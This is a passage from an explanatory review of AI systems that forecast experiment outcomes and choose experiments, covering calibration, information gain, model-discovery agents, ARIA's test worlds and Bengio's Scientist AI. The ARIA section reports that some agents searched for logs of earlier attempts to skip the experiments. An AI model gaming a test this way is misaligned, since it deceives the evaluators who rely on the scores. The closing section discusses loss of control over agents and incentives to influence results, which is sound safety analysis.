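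Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly but made their rankings worse. Igoe and colleagues got better results from a statistical correction that fits two numbers for each model and dataset, one to shift the log-odds of the forecasts and one to scale them. It lowered Opus 5's Brier score to 0.200 and GPT-5.6 Sol's to 0.206, closing about three-quarters of the gap between Opus 5 and the best Ibis0 model. But the correction requires known results from the same kind of experiment, so it can't be used for a new type of test.

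### Overreacting to single results

To check whether the models' updates were the right size, Igoe and colleagues grouped the updates by weight of evidence. They then compared how often the hypotheses in each group turned out to be supported with the rate for hypotheses that started from a similar probability but whose probability barely changed. If updates of 10 decibans are the right size, the odds of support in that group should be ten times the odds for the comparison hypotheses. The slope of the log of this odds ratio against the weight of evidence, with both in the same units, is 1 for a forecaster whose updates are the right size and below 1 for one who overreacts.

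Every model had a slope below 1. The slope was 0.13 for the untrained Qwen3 answering immediately, so its updates were about eight times too large. If a result moves such a model from 50% to 91%, an update of 10 decibans, the evidence on average justifies an update of only 1.3 decibans, to 57%.

A model can overreact to each result and still learn little overall. Opus 5 moved only 1.4 decibans closer to the truth over 16 results, the least of any model, although its slope was also below 1, a sign of overreaction. This can happen when large moves in opposite directions cancel out.

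The slopes probably exaggerate the problem for models that write their probabilities as text, because part of each change comes from random variation in the output, which pulls the slope towards zero. The best slope, 0.89 for the version of Ibis0 that answers immediately, was statistically compatible with 1. But the calculation leaves out updates of exactly zero, which were 68% of that model's updates, so the slope describes only the roughly one-third of results that changed the model's prediction.

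### Training with a proper scoring rule

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability that she actually believes. The Brier score is proper. If the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is zero only when q = p. The second is noise, which no forecast can remove. The logarithmic score is also proper. It penalises a forecaster by the logarithm of 1 over the probability she gave to what happened.

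A penalty equal to the absolute difference between forecast and outcome isn't proper. If the true chance is 70%, forecasting 70% gives an average penalty of 0.42, while forecasting 100% gives only 0.30, so the rule rewards false certainty. Rewarding a language model only for correct answers has a related fault, because it encourages the model to guess when it is uncertain (*Reaching Beyond the Mode*, 2026).

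*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) and *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) used proper scores to train language models to state how confident they are in their own answers. Igoe and colleagues applied the same kind of training to the outcome of an experiment. They made three versions of Ibis0 from Qwen3:

- **Immediate answer:** the model writes a probability and nothing else. For each training case it produces several, and training reinforces those with a better Brier score than the group's average.
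- **With reasoning:** the same, but the model writes out its reasoning first.
- **Classifier:** one numerical output replaces the part of the network that produces text, and training minimises the logarithmic score.

All three beat the constant forecast on every dataset. Reasoning improved Qwen3's forecasts before training, but afterwards the version without reasoning did slightly better.

The classifier had the best Brier score and the best ranking, but it handled individual results worse than the other two versions, with a slope of 0.41. It was also more sensitive to order, giving a strong supporting result about one deciban more weight when it came first rather than later. Igoe and colleagues also showed each model a supporting result together with a made-up opposite result of the same size. By Bayes' rule, the pair should shift the log-odds by the sum of their separate effects. The classifier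 missed that sum by 4.2 decibans on average, the other Ibis0 versions by about 0.9 and 1.0, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with no special training, by 0.3.

The training carried over only partly to unfamiliar data. Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two datasets and tested it on the third. Its probabilities stayed much better calibrated than Qwen3's, but its ranking ability hardly improved, and it beat the constant forecast only on the knockout data. The calibration may have carried over mainly because all three datasets contain equal numbers of right and wrong claims. A model that has learned to centre its forecasts on 50% would look well calibrated on any such dataset.

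### Two imagined results for each candidate

In the selection test, each case starts with a hypothesis and 16 candidate experiments whose results are hidden. A method chooses one candidate, sees its result, and chooses again. The expected information gain (EIG) here concerns only whether the hypothesis is supported.

Nested Monte Carlo, the standard method for the sensor problem, would simulate many possible results for each candidate. The simulator would have to produce realistic results without knowing whether the candidate experiment succeeds. One could tell it whether the main hypothesis holds, but it would then have to work out what that implies for a different drug or cell line. Igoe and colleagues instead use the fact that each candidate tests a small hypothesis of its own, such as "belumosudil raises SGMS2 in HT-29 cells". Their estimator has two branches, one in which this local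 hypothesis holds and one in which it doesn't:

1. The belief model, which is the Ibis0 classifier, gives the probability of the local hypothesis.
2. A second trained model, the simulator, writes one plausible result for each branch.
3. The belief model gives the probability of the main hypothesis after each simulated result.
4. The estimator averages the entropies of those two probabilities, weighted by the probabilities of the branches, and subtracts the average from the current entropy.

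Suppose the main hypothesis is at 50% (1 bit of entropy) and the local hypothesis has a 40% chance of being true. A positive result would raise the main hypothesis to 80% (0.72 bits), and a negative one would lower it to 30% (0.88 bits). The expected information gain is 1 − 0.4 × 0.72 − 0.6 × 0.88 = 0.18 bits.

Each candidate requires five calls to a model, so scoring all 16 takes 80 calls. The simulator is another copy of Qwen3, trained on 180,000 real experiments and their results. In 83% of tests on new experiments, its simulated positive result was stronger evidence for the local hypothesis than its simulated negative result.

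### What calculation added

Igoe and colleagues ran the selection test on 512 cases from each dataset. The Ibis0 classifier measured the information gained under every method.

| How the first experiment is chosen | Information gained (bits) |
|---|---|
| Highest EIG, with simulated results | 0.155 |
| Highest EIG, with real results drawn from the training data | 0.131 |
| Asking a model directly which result would change its belief most | at most 0.062 |
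| At random | 0.023 |

For a hypothesis with a 50% probability, a gain of 0.155 bits is equivalent to moving to about 73%, 0.062 bits to 65%, and 0.023 bits to 59%.

The directly prompted models were Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3 and the immediate-answer version of Ibis0. Ibis0 did no better than the other three, although its probabilities were far better calibrated. This isn't very surprising, because its training rewarded accurate probabilities and never the choice of an experiment. The gain came only when a program computed the EIG from the probabilities and picked the experiment with the highest value. BED-LLM showed the same pattern in Twenty Questions.

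The test doesn't show that calibration was necessary for this gain. Igoe and colleagues report EIG results only with the Ibis0 classifier, so we don't know how well the same formula would have worked with Opus 5's probabilities, with or without the two-number correction. The classifier is also the least well calibrated of the three Ibis0 versions, so its accurate rankings may have mattered more than its calibration.

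The same classifier also chose the experiments and scored them by how far its own predictions moved, which favors a method that looks for results that will move those predictions. Overreaction to results then inflates the score. If the belief model in the worked example doubled every change in log-odds, the two results would take the main hypothesis to 94% and 16%, and the calculated gain would be 0.50 bits instead of 0.18. The classifier's slope of 0.41 implies that it exaggerates changes even more than this. It was also trained only on cases with 2 to 16 results, but the first choice in the selection test takes it from none to one.

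A second measure, the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer, is harder to inflate because confident moves toward a wrong answer lower it. By this measure, choosing by EIG needed 30% to 40% fewer experiments than random choice to reach a given probability, but was only slightly better than asking Opus 5. This advantage is much smaller than the 2.5-fold difference in bits and is probably closer to what a laboratory would notice.

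The advantage in bits also varied between datasets, and was largest for genetic associations and gene knockouts. On the drug data, the best EIG method and the best directly prompted model were statistically tied. Familiarity with the data may be part of the reason. For 53% of the genetic-association test hypotheses, the hidden result had appeared as evidence in the training data, compared with 10% for knockouts and 0.6% for drugs. Leaving those cases out hardly changed the forecasting scores, but Igoe and colleagues don't report the same check for the selection test.

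### From past results to new experiments

All the candidate experiments in the test have already been run, and roughly four in ten are unrelated controls. Avoiding the controls is enough to beat random choice, but a cancer biologist would rarely consider them anyway. The genetic catalogue also records almost no failures to find an association, so it gives the simulator few examples of negative results.

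In a real laboratory, perhaps one hypothesis in ten would hold, as in the raw data. A model trained on a balanced benchmark would then start with too high a probability. If it starts at 50% for a claim whose true chance is 10%, it is off by about 9.5 decibans, more than most single results would correct. Subtracting that amount from the log-odds would fix the error, but this requires knowing how often such hypotheses hold in the new setting.

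The test also treats every experiment as equally expensive. In the knockout data, one candidate may be a genome-wide screen in which the cells grow for about three weeks, and another may be a check of whether a gene is mutated in a cell line, the result of which may already be on file. Igoe and colleagues describe accounting for costs as a natural next step. If the screen is expected to yield 0.15 bits for $5,000 and the mutation check 0.05 bits for $50, a laboratory should do the check first, even though the screen ranks higher by EIG.

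## Automated scientists whose list of theories may be incomplete

*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) describes a laboratory robot in Aberystwyth that weighed the price of each experiment against its power to rule out hypotheses, a step that Igoe and colleagues leave for later. The robot was the forerunner of a more automated machine called Adam.

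The robot had to work out which yeast gene makes which enzyme in the pathway that produces three amino acids. In each experiment, it took a yeast strain with one gene deleted, added some of the pathway's compounds to the growth medium, and recorded whether the yeast grew. Its control program started from a logical model of the pathway, listed the gene functions that would explain the results so far, and removed any hypothesis that a new result contradicted.

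For each possible experiment, the program estimated the total cost of finding the correct hypothesis as the price of that experiment plus the average price of an experiment multiplied by the number still needed afterwards. Suppose eight hypotheses are equally likely and a typical experiment costs £10. Experiment P costs £2 and would separate one hypothesis from the other seven. Experiment Q costs £4 and would split them four and four. After Q, two more experiments are enough, for a total of £24. After P, there is a seven-in-eight chance that seven hypotheses remain, which take up to three more experiments, so the expected total is about £28. The program would therefore pick Q, although P is cheaper.

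This strategy cost about a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random. King and colleagues also found it competitive with human choices.

All the hypotheses came from one model of one pathway. If a gene did something the model couldn't represent, the right hypothesis would never be on the list. Elimination gives some protection against this, because if every hypothesis conflicts with some result, none are left. Bayes' rule doesn't reveal this problem, because it rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 however badly all the hypotheses fit.

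### Twelve readings in the wrong place

Choosing experiments by EIG can make this worse by collecting data that hide the mistake. Suppose a chemist wants to know how the rate of a reaction depends on the amount of catalyst, between 0 and 1 gram. Every theory on the list has the form rate = b × amount, with b unknown, but the true rate is the square of the amount. Each reading has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the prior for b is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

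Under a proportional law, a reading at a larger amount always gives more information about b. The first reading has an EIG of 3.3 bits at 1 gram and 2.4 bits at half a gram, and 1 gram has the highest EIG for every later reading too. A chemist who follows the EIG therefore takes all twelve readings at 1 gram. The table gives the average outcome.

| | All twelve at 1 gram (highest EIG) | Twelve spread evenly |
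|---|---|---|
| Estimate of b | 1.00 ± 0.03 | 0.75 ± 0.05 |
| Predicted rate at half a gram (truth: 0.25) | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Typical error between 0 and 1 gram | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Sum of squared misses, in units of the noise variance (about 11 if the law is right) | 11 | 26 |

The EIG design gives a more confident estimate but worse predictions than evenly spread readings. Its readings fit the wrong law perfectly, because amount and amount squared are equal at 1 gram. The evenly spread readings fit that law badly enough to make the chemist suspicious.

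Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, studied this effect in simulations. In one set, the truth was a quadratic curve, and the model was a straight line, a quadratic or a cubic. Adaptive design biased the result only for the straight line, the one misspecified model. The bias was larger when the best available model was further from the truth. For models of this kind, the best next experiment doesn't depend on earlier results, so even a very surprising reading doesn't change which experiments follow. The same pattern appeared in a simulated experiment on people's preferences, where earlier results do affect which experiment comes next.

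They also found that models that assume noisier observations are less affected. In the catalyst example, assuming more noise helps little. If the chemist assumes a noise of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the error bars become three times as wide, but the chemist still takes the readings at 1 gram. The prediction at half a gram is still 0.50, and the true value is nearly six standard deviations away.

Other remedies work better here, at a price that can be calculated:

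- **Reserve some readings.** If four of the twelve readings are spread evenly and eight stay at 1 gram, the sum of squared misses averages 23. A correct law would exceed 20 only about one time in twenty. If the proportional law had been right, the four readings would have cost 0.18 of the 5.1 bits about b.
- **Add a correction.** Zhu and Hainy's correction for a faulty simulator is a general version of this. With an extra term, rate = b × amount + c × amount², the EIG divides the readings between half a gram and 1 gram, and the chemist finds the true curve. If the proportional law had been right, the prediction at half a gram would have been about three times less certain.

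Setting aside some readings only shows that something is wrong. The correction repairs the model, but the chemist has to guess what kind of correction to allow. The maximin score from the sensor methods is another option, but it is slow to compute.

### Adding laws when the best one fits badly

Two systems from 2026 let a language model add theories during the investigation, while ordinary numerical software does the fitting and computes the probabilities. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, tested the first of them mainly on ChemBench, a set of 57 simulated enzyme reactions. The task is to find a formula for the reaction rate from seven inputs, including temperature, acidity and the concentrations of several substances. The agent works as follows:

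1. **Start.** The list holds nine textbook rate laws and up to twelve more that the language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, proposes after seeing three readings.
2. **Weigh.** Software fits each law's constants and gives the law a weight that rises with the quality of the fit and falls with the number of constants. With 25 readings, each additional constant divides the weight by five.
3. **Choose.** The next experiment is the one where the laws' predictions disagree most, counting each law in proportion to its weight.
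4. **Check.** If the best law's median error on the readings is above a threshold, the language model sees where the current laws fail and proposes six more.
5. **Prune.** The list holds at most 24 laws. It shrinks to six when one law has over 90% of the weight and fits well.

The disagreement among the laws' predictions is a quick substitute for EIG. For one reading with noise of standard deviation σ, the EIG is roughly ½ ln(1 + V/σ²), where V is the variance of those predictions. In the catalyst example, suppose someone adds the law rate = c × amount² after the twelve readings at 1 gram. Both laws predict the same rate at 1 gram, so they fit those readings equally well. They differ most at half a gram, where the original law predicts 0.50 and the new one 0.25, so the next reading goes there. A typical result makes the true law about 23 times as probable as the other.

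But step 4 would not have prompted anyone to add the law, because the error on the twelve readings was no larger than the noise. Murphy's agent is less likely to have this problem because it starts with several kinds of law and spreads its readings to tell them apart. Murphy acknowledges that, because the agent takes the median, one highly informative failure among many good fits may not trigger the search for new laws.

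A run passes if the typical error in the logarithm of one plus the rate is below 0.05. After 25 readings, 78.4% of the agent's 171 runs passed, compared with 15.8% for LLM-AutoSciLab, an earlier system that combines a language model with a program that searches for formulas. Allowing new laws raised the pass rate after 15 readings by 33 percentage points compared with using only the nine textbook laws, and by 40 points on the 48 reactions that none of the nine describes. That gain includes the laws proposed at the start, so it doesn't show how much the later additions contributed. In a smaller test on twelve reactions, choosing experiments by disagreement cut the squared prediction error by 69% compared with random experiments.

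The agent can still settle on the wrong kind of law. In one reaction, the rate was a simple power of the concentration, but after 15 readings the agent had chosen a curve that levels off at high concentrations. The agent failed the test, which LLM-AutoSciLab passed.

A list of theories can include the right mechanism but model the noise incorrectly. Murphy shows this with a simulated nerve cell, testing whether it has a particular extra electric current. Real cells have a limited number of ion channels, which open and close at random. Software that ignored this randomness and attributed every irregularity to measurement error favoured the wrong answer when there were fewer than about 1,000 channels. When the software simulated the channels' randomness, the evidence favoured the right answer at every noise level tested.

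### Which law, and which constants

The second system, BMD (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026, *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*), proposes new laws after every reading, so it needs no alarm. Claude Opus 5.5 proposes twelve laws at the start and three more in each round, and the software keeps the twelve with the most support. The language model is given each law's probability, fitted constants and errors on every reading. Every fifth round, it can have up to two discarded laws refitted on the data collected since. In tests on ChemBench and on simulated motion under unknown forces, the predictions were worst when the language model was given neither the probabilities nor the errors.

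BMD also chooses experiments differently. A theory in this setting has two parts: a type of law, which Yuh and colleagues call a family, and values for its constants. The EIG splits exactly along the same line:

total information = information about the family + information about the constants, given the family.

The next table shows the split in a made-up case with two families, L and Q, each with two possible settings of its constants. Each of the four combinations starts with a probability of 25%, and each experiment has a positive or a negative result. The four middle columns give the chance of a positive result under each combination.

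| Experiment | L, setting 1 | L, setting 2 | Q, setting 1 | Q, setting 2 | Bits about the family | Bits about the constants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Y | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Z | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

The information about the family depends only on the average chances within each family. For Z, these averages are 0.7 for L and 0.3 for Q, which differ only a little. Murphy's measure of disagreement also compares only the families' averages, so it would give Y a score of zero. Comparing only averages is sensible if the aim is to identify the mechanism, but for prediction, the right family with the wrong constants may be no use.

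Yuh and colleagues ran the system with each part of the EIG alone, with both together, and with EPIG, the prediction-oriented score from data labelling. The table gives the final prediction error as a share of the error when experiments are chosen at random.

| How experiments are chosen | ChemBench | BoxingGym (ecology, statistics) | ForceBench (motion under forces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total EIG | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.002 |
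| Information about the family only | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Information about the constants only | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| EPIG | not tested | 0.23 | 0.03 |

Total EIG did best in every column, but the size of the gain is uncertain because each method generated its own initial list of laws, and luck in those proposals affects the comparison. In a later comparison on ForceBench, the other methods eventually came close to total EIG.

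Across four benchmarks, BMD had a lower final error than LLM-AutoSciLab and than a language model predicting directly from the data. It also found exact laws on three benchmarks where LLM-AutoSciLab found none, though LLM-AutoSciLab produced usable predictions in only 8 of its 15 runs on BoxingGym. Nobody has yet compared BMD directly with Murphy's agent. The two systems use different language models, and BMD's version of ChemBench has nine tasks instead of 57. BMD also hides variable names on most tasks, which makes it harder for the language model to recall a textbook formula.

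Another test checked how much the numerical software adds once the right law is on the list. Each case had 20 random readings and a list of the true law and eleven alternatives. Claude Opus 5.5 picked the true law in 172 of 217 cases, and choosing by the calculated evidence was right in 184. Claude did better on enzyme reactions and physical laws (152 of 160, against 142), but the calculation did much better on the other two benchmarks (42 of 57, against 20). Even when Claude had chosen the law, fitting the constants by software reduced the average error by about 40%.

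### How sure the software was

Both systems divide all the probability among the laws now on the list and set none aside for a law that nobody has proposed. Yuh and colleagues followed six earlier BMD runs, which targeted a reaction between two substrates, until the right kind of law joined the list. That law had no probability before it joined, and then got more than 99.9999% in all six runs. In one run, it later fell below 50% and regained a lasting lead only in round 17, twelve rounds after it first appeared. Someone who read these figures as the chance that a law is true would have been badly misled at least twice in that run.

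EIG didn't clearly help find the missing law either. The right law appeared in rounds 7, 9 and 18 when EIG chose the experiments, and in rounds 5, 7 and 9 when they were random. Six runs on one reaction are too few to show that random experiments are better, but the result makes sense because EIG only compares laws already on the list, so it can't select experiments specifically to reveal a missing one.

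In the one run with reported interval coverage, the EIG design also produced overconfident forecasts. Its 90% intervals contained the true value 77% of the time, compared with 90% for random experiments, because its intervals were about 30% narrower. Its forecasts were still slightly more accurate overall by the logarithmic score, so a chemist who only wants good predictions would choose it. For a decision about safety, where missing theories are themselves a danger, the width of the intervals matters more than the score.

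Software can have the right law and still estimate its constants badly. On a hard version of the same reaction, Yuh and colleagues gave the software the correct formula and 63 readings. For one constant, whose true value was 50, the estimates in 27 runs ranged from 11 to 28, and the 90% interval excluded 50 in every run. The prior probably contributed, because BMD's usual prior for a positive constant is centred on 1, which puts 50 almost four standard deviations away on a logarithmic scale.

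### Language models that choose experiments by judgement

Both systems use a formula to choose experiments. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can choose good experiments themselves. It has ten simulated environments built from published scientific models, including the two-source problem used for the sensors, the growth of dugongs, survival after a mastectomy and the spread of a disease. An agent runs up to ten experiments, then makes predictions.

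The benchmark scores each experiment by its EIG under the simulator's true model and compares it with the best of 100 random candidates. An agent with a wrong theory therefore cannot earn a good score by choosing experiments that look informative only under that theory. In a separate test, the agent writes an explanation for a second model that has no data, and is scored on how well that model predicts.

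GPT-4o chose the most informative experiments of the six models tested, which also included Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models are now old, so their scores say little about current ones, but the kinds of mistakes are still instructive:

- Telling the models what the data were about often made their predictions worse. In some cases, a model started from a strong assumption, such as a signal that fades symmetrically around the origin, and kept it when the data disagreed.
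- In a task about choosing between money now and more money later, predictions got worse with more experiments.
- Letting the model write and fit statistical models didn't reliably help. With so few data, it tended to choose forms that were too simple, such as a straight line for a curved relationship.

The first and third of these are cases of misspecification. The language model had no explicit list of theories, but it behaved as though it were considering only one. Murphy later ran the agent with explicit laws on seven of the environments, using Claude Opus 4.7. On the five simplest, it matched or beat the version of the statistical approach that Gandhi and colleagues had tested, and on the spread of disease it did better by orders of magnitude.

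In ChemBench, a language model that predicted reaction rates directly from the data did slightly better with experiments it had chosen itself than with those chosen by Murphy's formula. The formula picks experiments that distinguish between explicit laws, and these apparently aren't the most useful examples for a model that doesn't write any laws down.

### Worlds with unfamiliar laws

A language model might do well on these benchmarks by recalling textbook science. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) tried to prevent this by inventing worlds whose laws differ from those on Earth. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes the tests. The five worlds cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships, and each has about five hidden rules and three to six simulated instruments. The rules remain secret so that later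 models cannot learn them in training.

The agent, called Albert, splits the work among several copies of a language model. One copy explores, another proposes several competing hypotheses with experiments to test them, a third picks the most useful hypothesis to test next, and a fourth runs the experiment. Albert does not calculate EIG. It can run for up to 24 hours, and exact rules in the best of three attempts count toward the score.

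| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | all 5 rules | 2 rules |
| Causal relationships | all but 1 | all |
| Ecology, genetics, physics | at most 3 of 5 in each | at most 3 of 5 in each |

Scores rose sharply with newer models over the preceding six months, and stronger models have appeared since. The chemistry result shows that a language model can propose and confirm rules that contradict what it learned in training. The other three sciences had some rules that no model found. Because the score covers the agent as a whole, we can't tell whether it never thought of those rules or never ran the experiment that would have revealed them. Rowstron and Chadha also don't subtract points for false rules. An agent that reports three true rules and two false ones gets the same score as an agent that reports only the three true rules, although a researcher who relied on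 the first agent's list would be wrong about two of the five.

In a second ARIA test, the agent looks for the best alloy recipe rather than a law. It mixes 40 ingredients, sees noisy measurements, and pays for each experiment after the first 15. Four models attempted the test 50 times in each of several set-ups. Surprisingly, letting the models write their own programs or pass general advice from one attempt to the next did not automatically help much. With programming allowed, Gemini 3.1 found the best alloys on average but used about 159 experiments, while GPT-5.4 used about 35. GPT-5.4 used about 22 when it also had advice from earlier attempts. Many of the Gemini programs fitted statistical models and searched huge numbers of recipes, and they often ran out of time or memory.

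In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts when they could access the files, which saved them from running the experiments. ARIA now isolates each run.

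## Scientist AI as a designer of experiments

The automated scientists in the ARIA tests are agents: each has a goal, operates instruments and changes its plans as results come in. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants AI to help with science without working this way. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions but pursue no goals. They fear that people could lose control of highly capable agents, and they argue that AI can speed up research without being one. To build the system, Bengio founded the Montreal organisation LawZero in June 2025, and donors provided $40 million, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

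### One network for theories and one for answers

One part of Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues call the world model, generates causal theories that explain the data, each with a posterior probability. These theories describe which facts directly cause which others. The other part, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability of that answer, averaged over the theories. For test A on the compound and the answer "positive", it should return the posterior predictive probability of 74%.

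We can calculate that average by hand for three theories, but not for every theory that language or mathematics can express, so a neural network learns to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues separate the two parts because a theory is often much easier to state than to use. The rules of Go fit on a page, for example, but playing Go well takes a large network. They argue that a fairly small number of well-chosen experiments could in principle determine the laws of physics, which are short. The inference machine could then train on unlimited data simulated from those laws.

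More computing therefore makes the inference machine's answers closer to the correct average. Only experiments can reduce the epistemic uncertainty.

### A prior that halves with every bit

The prior probability of a theory halves with each additional bit needed to write it down. A theory 10 bits longer than its rival therefore starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's probability. It can become more probable than the rival only by fitting the data better.

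In the chemist example from the last section, suppose the true law, which squares the amount of catalyst, takes 3 bits more to write than the proportional law, so it starts at odds of 1 to 8. It would typically fit twelve readings at evenly spread amounts of catalyst about 1,800 times better than the proportional law, raising its odds to more than 200 to 1. If the chemist takes all twelve readings at 1 gram, both laws fit equally well, and the wrong one stays at the 89% probability it started with because it is shorter.

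The prior also indicates how much evidence a complicated theory needs. A theory 500 bits long starts with a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰⁰. If each result favours it over the averaged forecast by half a bit, the theory needs about a thousand results to become probable.

A theory's length depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a special symbol for squaring, the chemist's second law might be as short as the first. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question and say it is still open whether Bayesian methods are neutral enough about the choice of theories.

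The list of theories can still be incomplete. The prior rules out no theory for being too long, but the generator has to find the right one. Bengio and colleagues compare this search to a visually impaired person looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Analogy and luck help, but only visiting every spot guarantees success. They suggest giving the system all existing scientific theories as candidates, so that it would at least not miss one that people already know.

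Limited computing power also affects which theories the system favors. If the inference machine can't compute what a theory predicts, it will underestimate how well that theory fits the data. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues expect the system to favor the approximations of chemistry over quantum physics for large molecules. That is sensible for prediction, but it means the probabilities partly reflect how easy a theory is to use.

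### How the system would learn to propose experiments

Bengio and colleagues describe research as a cycle. The system generates competing theories to explain the data so far and proposes experiments that should distinguish between them. People then run or simulate those experiments, the results are added to the data, and the cycle repeats.

Nobody can list every possible experiment, so they propose training a network, the experiment generator, to write experiments directly. It needs a score to learn from, which a second network, the information-gain estimator, supplies. The estimator reads the description of an experiment and predicts its expected information gain (EIG). Its training examples are all simulated:

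1. Draw a candidate experiment from an exploratory version of the generator.
2. Draw a theory relevant to that experiment from the posterior.
3. Draw an outcome that would be likely if that theory were right.
4. Divide the probability of the outcome under the theory by its posterior predictive probability, and take the logarithm. This number is the target that the estimator learns to predict.

The proposal contains no equations, but the compound example has all the quantities needed to run these steps for test A.

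| Theory drawn | Outcome drawn | How often | Target (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 or T2 | positive | 72% | 0.28 |
| T1 or T2 | negative | 8% | −1.38 |
| T3 | positive | 2% | −2.89 |
| T3 | negative | 18% | 1.79 |

No single target is close to the EIG of A, but their average is exactly the EIG, 0.36 bits. A network that minimises its squared error learns to predict the average target for each experiment. It can also learn from similar experiments, so it doesn't need thousands of simulations of each one. The inference machine also computes the average over theories in a single step, whereas nested Monte Carlo has to simulate it for every reading.

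The weak point is the posterior predictive probability in step 4. Errors in it don't cancel out over many draws. If the inference machine gives outcomes the probability q(y) when the true average over the theories is p(y), the average target becomes

EIG + average of log [p(y) / q(y)],

and the second term is never negative. An inaccurate forecast therefore makes an experiment look more informative than it is. Test C, the coin toss, has an EIG of zero. If the inference machine mistakenly gave C an 80% chance of being positive, C would score 0.32 bits, almost as much as A. A generator that looks for high scores would be drawn to such mistakes.

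### Sampling in proportion to a score

The experiment generator would be a GFlowNet, short for generative flow network. This type of network builds an object step by step and learns to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to its score. Suppose an experiment consists of a drug, D or E, and a cell line, 1 or 2, and the scores are as follows:

| | Line 1 | Line 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
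| Drug D | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Drug E | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The generator should choose drug D 80% of the time, because D has 0.40 of the total of 0.50. It should then choose line 1 for three-quarters of the D experiments, so that it proposes D with line 1 60% of the time, matching that experiment's share of the total. With twenty choices instead of two, there would be too many combinations to add up, so the network learns to estimate the totals. Training adjusts it until its total at each step equals the sum of the totals that can follow.

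Bengio and colleagues ask only that the probability of choosing an experiment increase with its information gain. If the probability were proportional to the gain, the generator would choose test A for the compound 40% of the time, B 60% and C never. The average gain would be 0.46 bits, compared with 0.53 for always running B.

That loss comes with some protection against misspecification. Always choosing the highest EIG led the chemist to take every reading at 1 gram, where the wrong law fitted perfectly. Proportional sampling would still take readings near half a gram about a quarter as often as near 1 gram, even late in the experiment, so some readings would fall where the proportional law fails.

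### What exists so far

Researchers have used GFlowNets to generate causal models and to sample them approximately from the posterior. Bengio and colleagues caution that these tests covered only domain-specific theories short enough for a network much smaller than those of the leading AI models. Whether the method scales up is still unknown, and they knew of no one who had tried this family of inference methods at the scale of the leading models.

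The complete cycle was still a plan in the 2026 literature. *AI Safety* (2026) refers to Scientist AI as a set of design requirements. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formally describes the inference machine, which it calls the Predictor. It specifies only the requirements for preparing the Predictor's training data and leaves the question of how to approximate the posterior efficiently to future work. Other teams have built systems that do parts of the same job, mostly with other methods.

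| Part of the cycle | Closest working system | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing theories | Murphy's agent | at most 24 laws for one reaction |
| Simulating outcomes | Igoe and colleagues' simulator | trained on 180,000 cancer-biology experiments |
| Estimating information gain | Igoe and colleagues' estimator | 16 candidates per choice |
| Proposing experiments | Kriz and colleagues' trained questioner | a list of 200 animals |

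All four work in one narrow area at a time. This may not be much of a drawback, since Bengio and colleagues expect specialised versions to be enough for most research. For problems that need broader knowledge, they suggest deriving a specialised network from a general Scientist AI.

### Whether seeking information takes an agent

Passive data often can't settle a causal question. Suppose two genes are each active in half of all cells and match in 90% of them. One theory is that the first gene switches on the second, and the other is the reverse. Both theories predict the same observations, so watching more cells has an EIG of zero. If a biologist switches on the first gene, the second should be active in 90% of cells under the first theory and 50% under the other. With equal priors, one such cell has an EIG of 0.15 bits. Critics of Scientist AI conclude that an AI that can't act will always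 lag behind one that can.

In Bengio and colleagues' plan, someone other than the AI acts on the world. They say that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goal-directedness, which they define as preferring one outcome in the environment to another. By this definition, a chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but a classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities is not. Scientist AI would have intelligence, but its only actions would be to give probabilities, and it would keep no memory between questions. On this view, it would propose an experiment by sampling from a distribution that the data determine.

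Some evidence suggests that choosing experiments doesn't require an agent. In the cancer-biology test, applying the EIG formula to a model's probabilities gained more information than asking any of the models directly which experiment to run.

But a system that selects experiments for their information does seem to have information as a goal. Murphy makes the connection explicit by deriving the EIG from the value of information, a 1966 concept that measures how much an experiment helps someone achieve their goals. The EIG is the special case in which the goal is accurate beliefs. Bengio and colleagues include greater knowledge of the environment among the goals that a dangerous agent would probably acquire, whatever its original purpose. They also warn that asking Scientist AI for plans of action could bring back the risks they want to avoid, and a proposed experiment is a plan of action.

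The way experiments are scored answers part of this objection. For the compound, a positive result from test B reduces the uncertainty about the theories by 0.92 bits, and a negative result reduces it by only 0.14 bits. A system rewarded for the actual reduction would therefore have an incentive to bring about a positive result. The proposed estimator learns from simulated outcomes, and its score for B is 0.53 bits whatever the laboratory finds, so the generator has an incentive to favor some experiments over others but not to influence their results.

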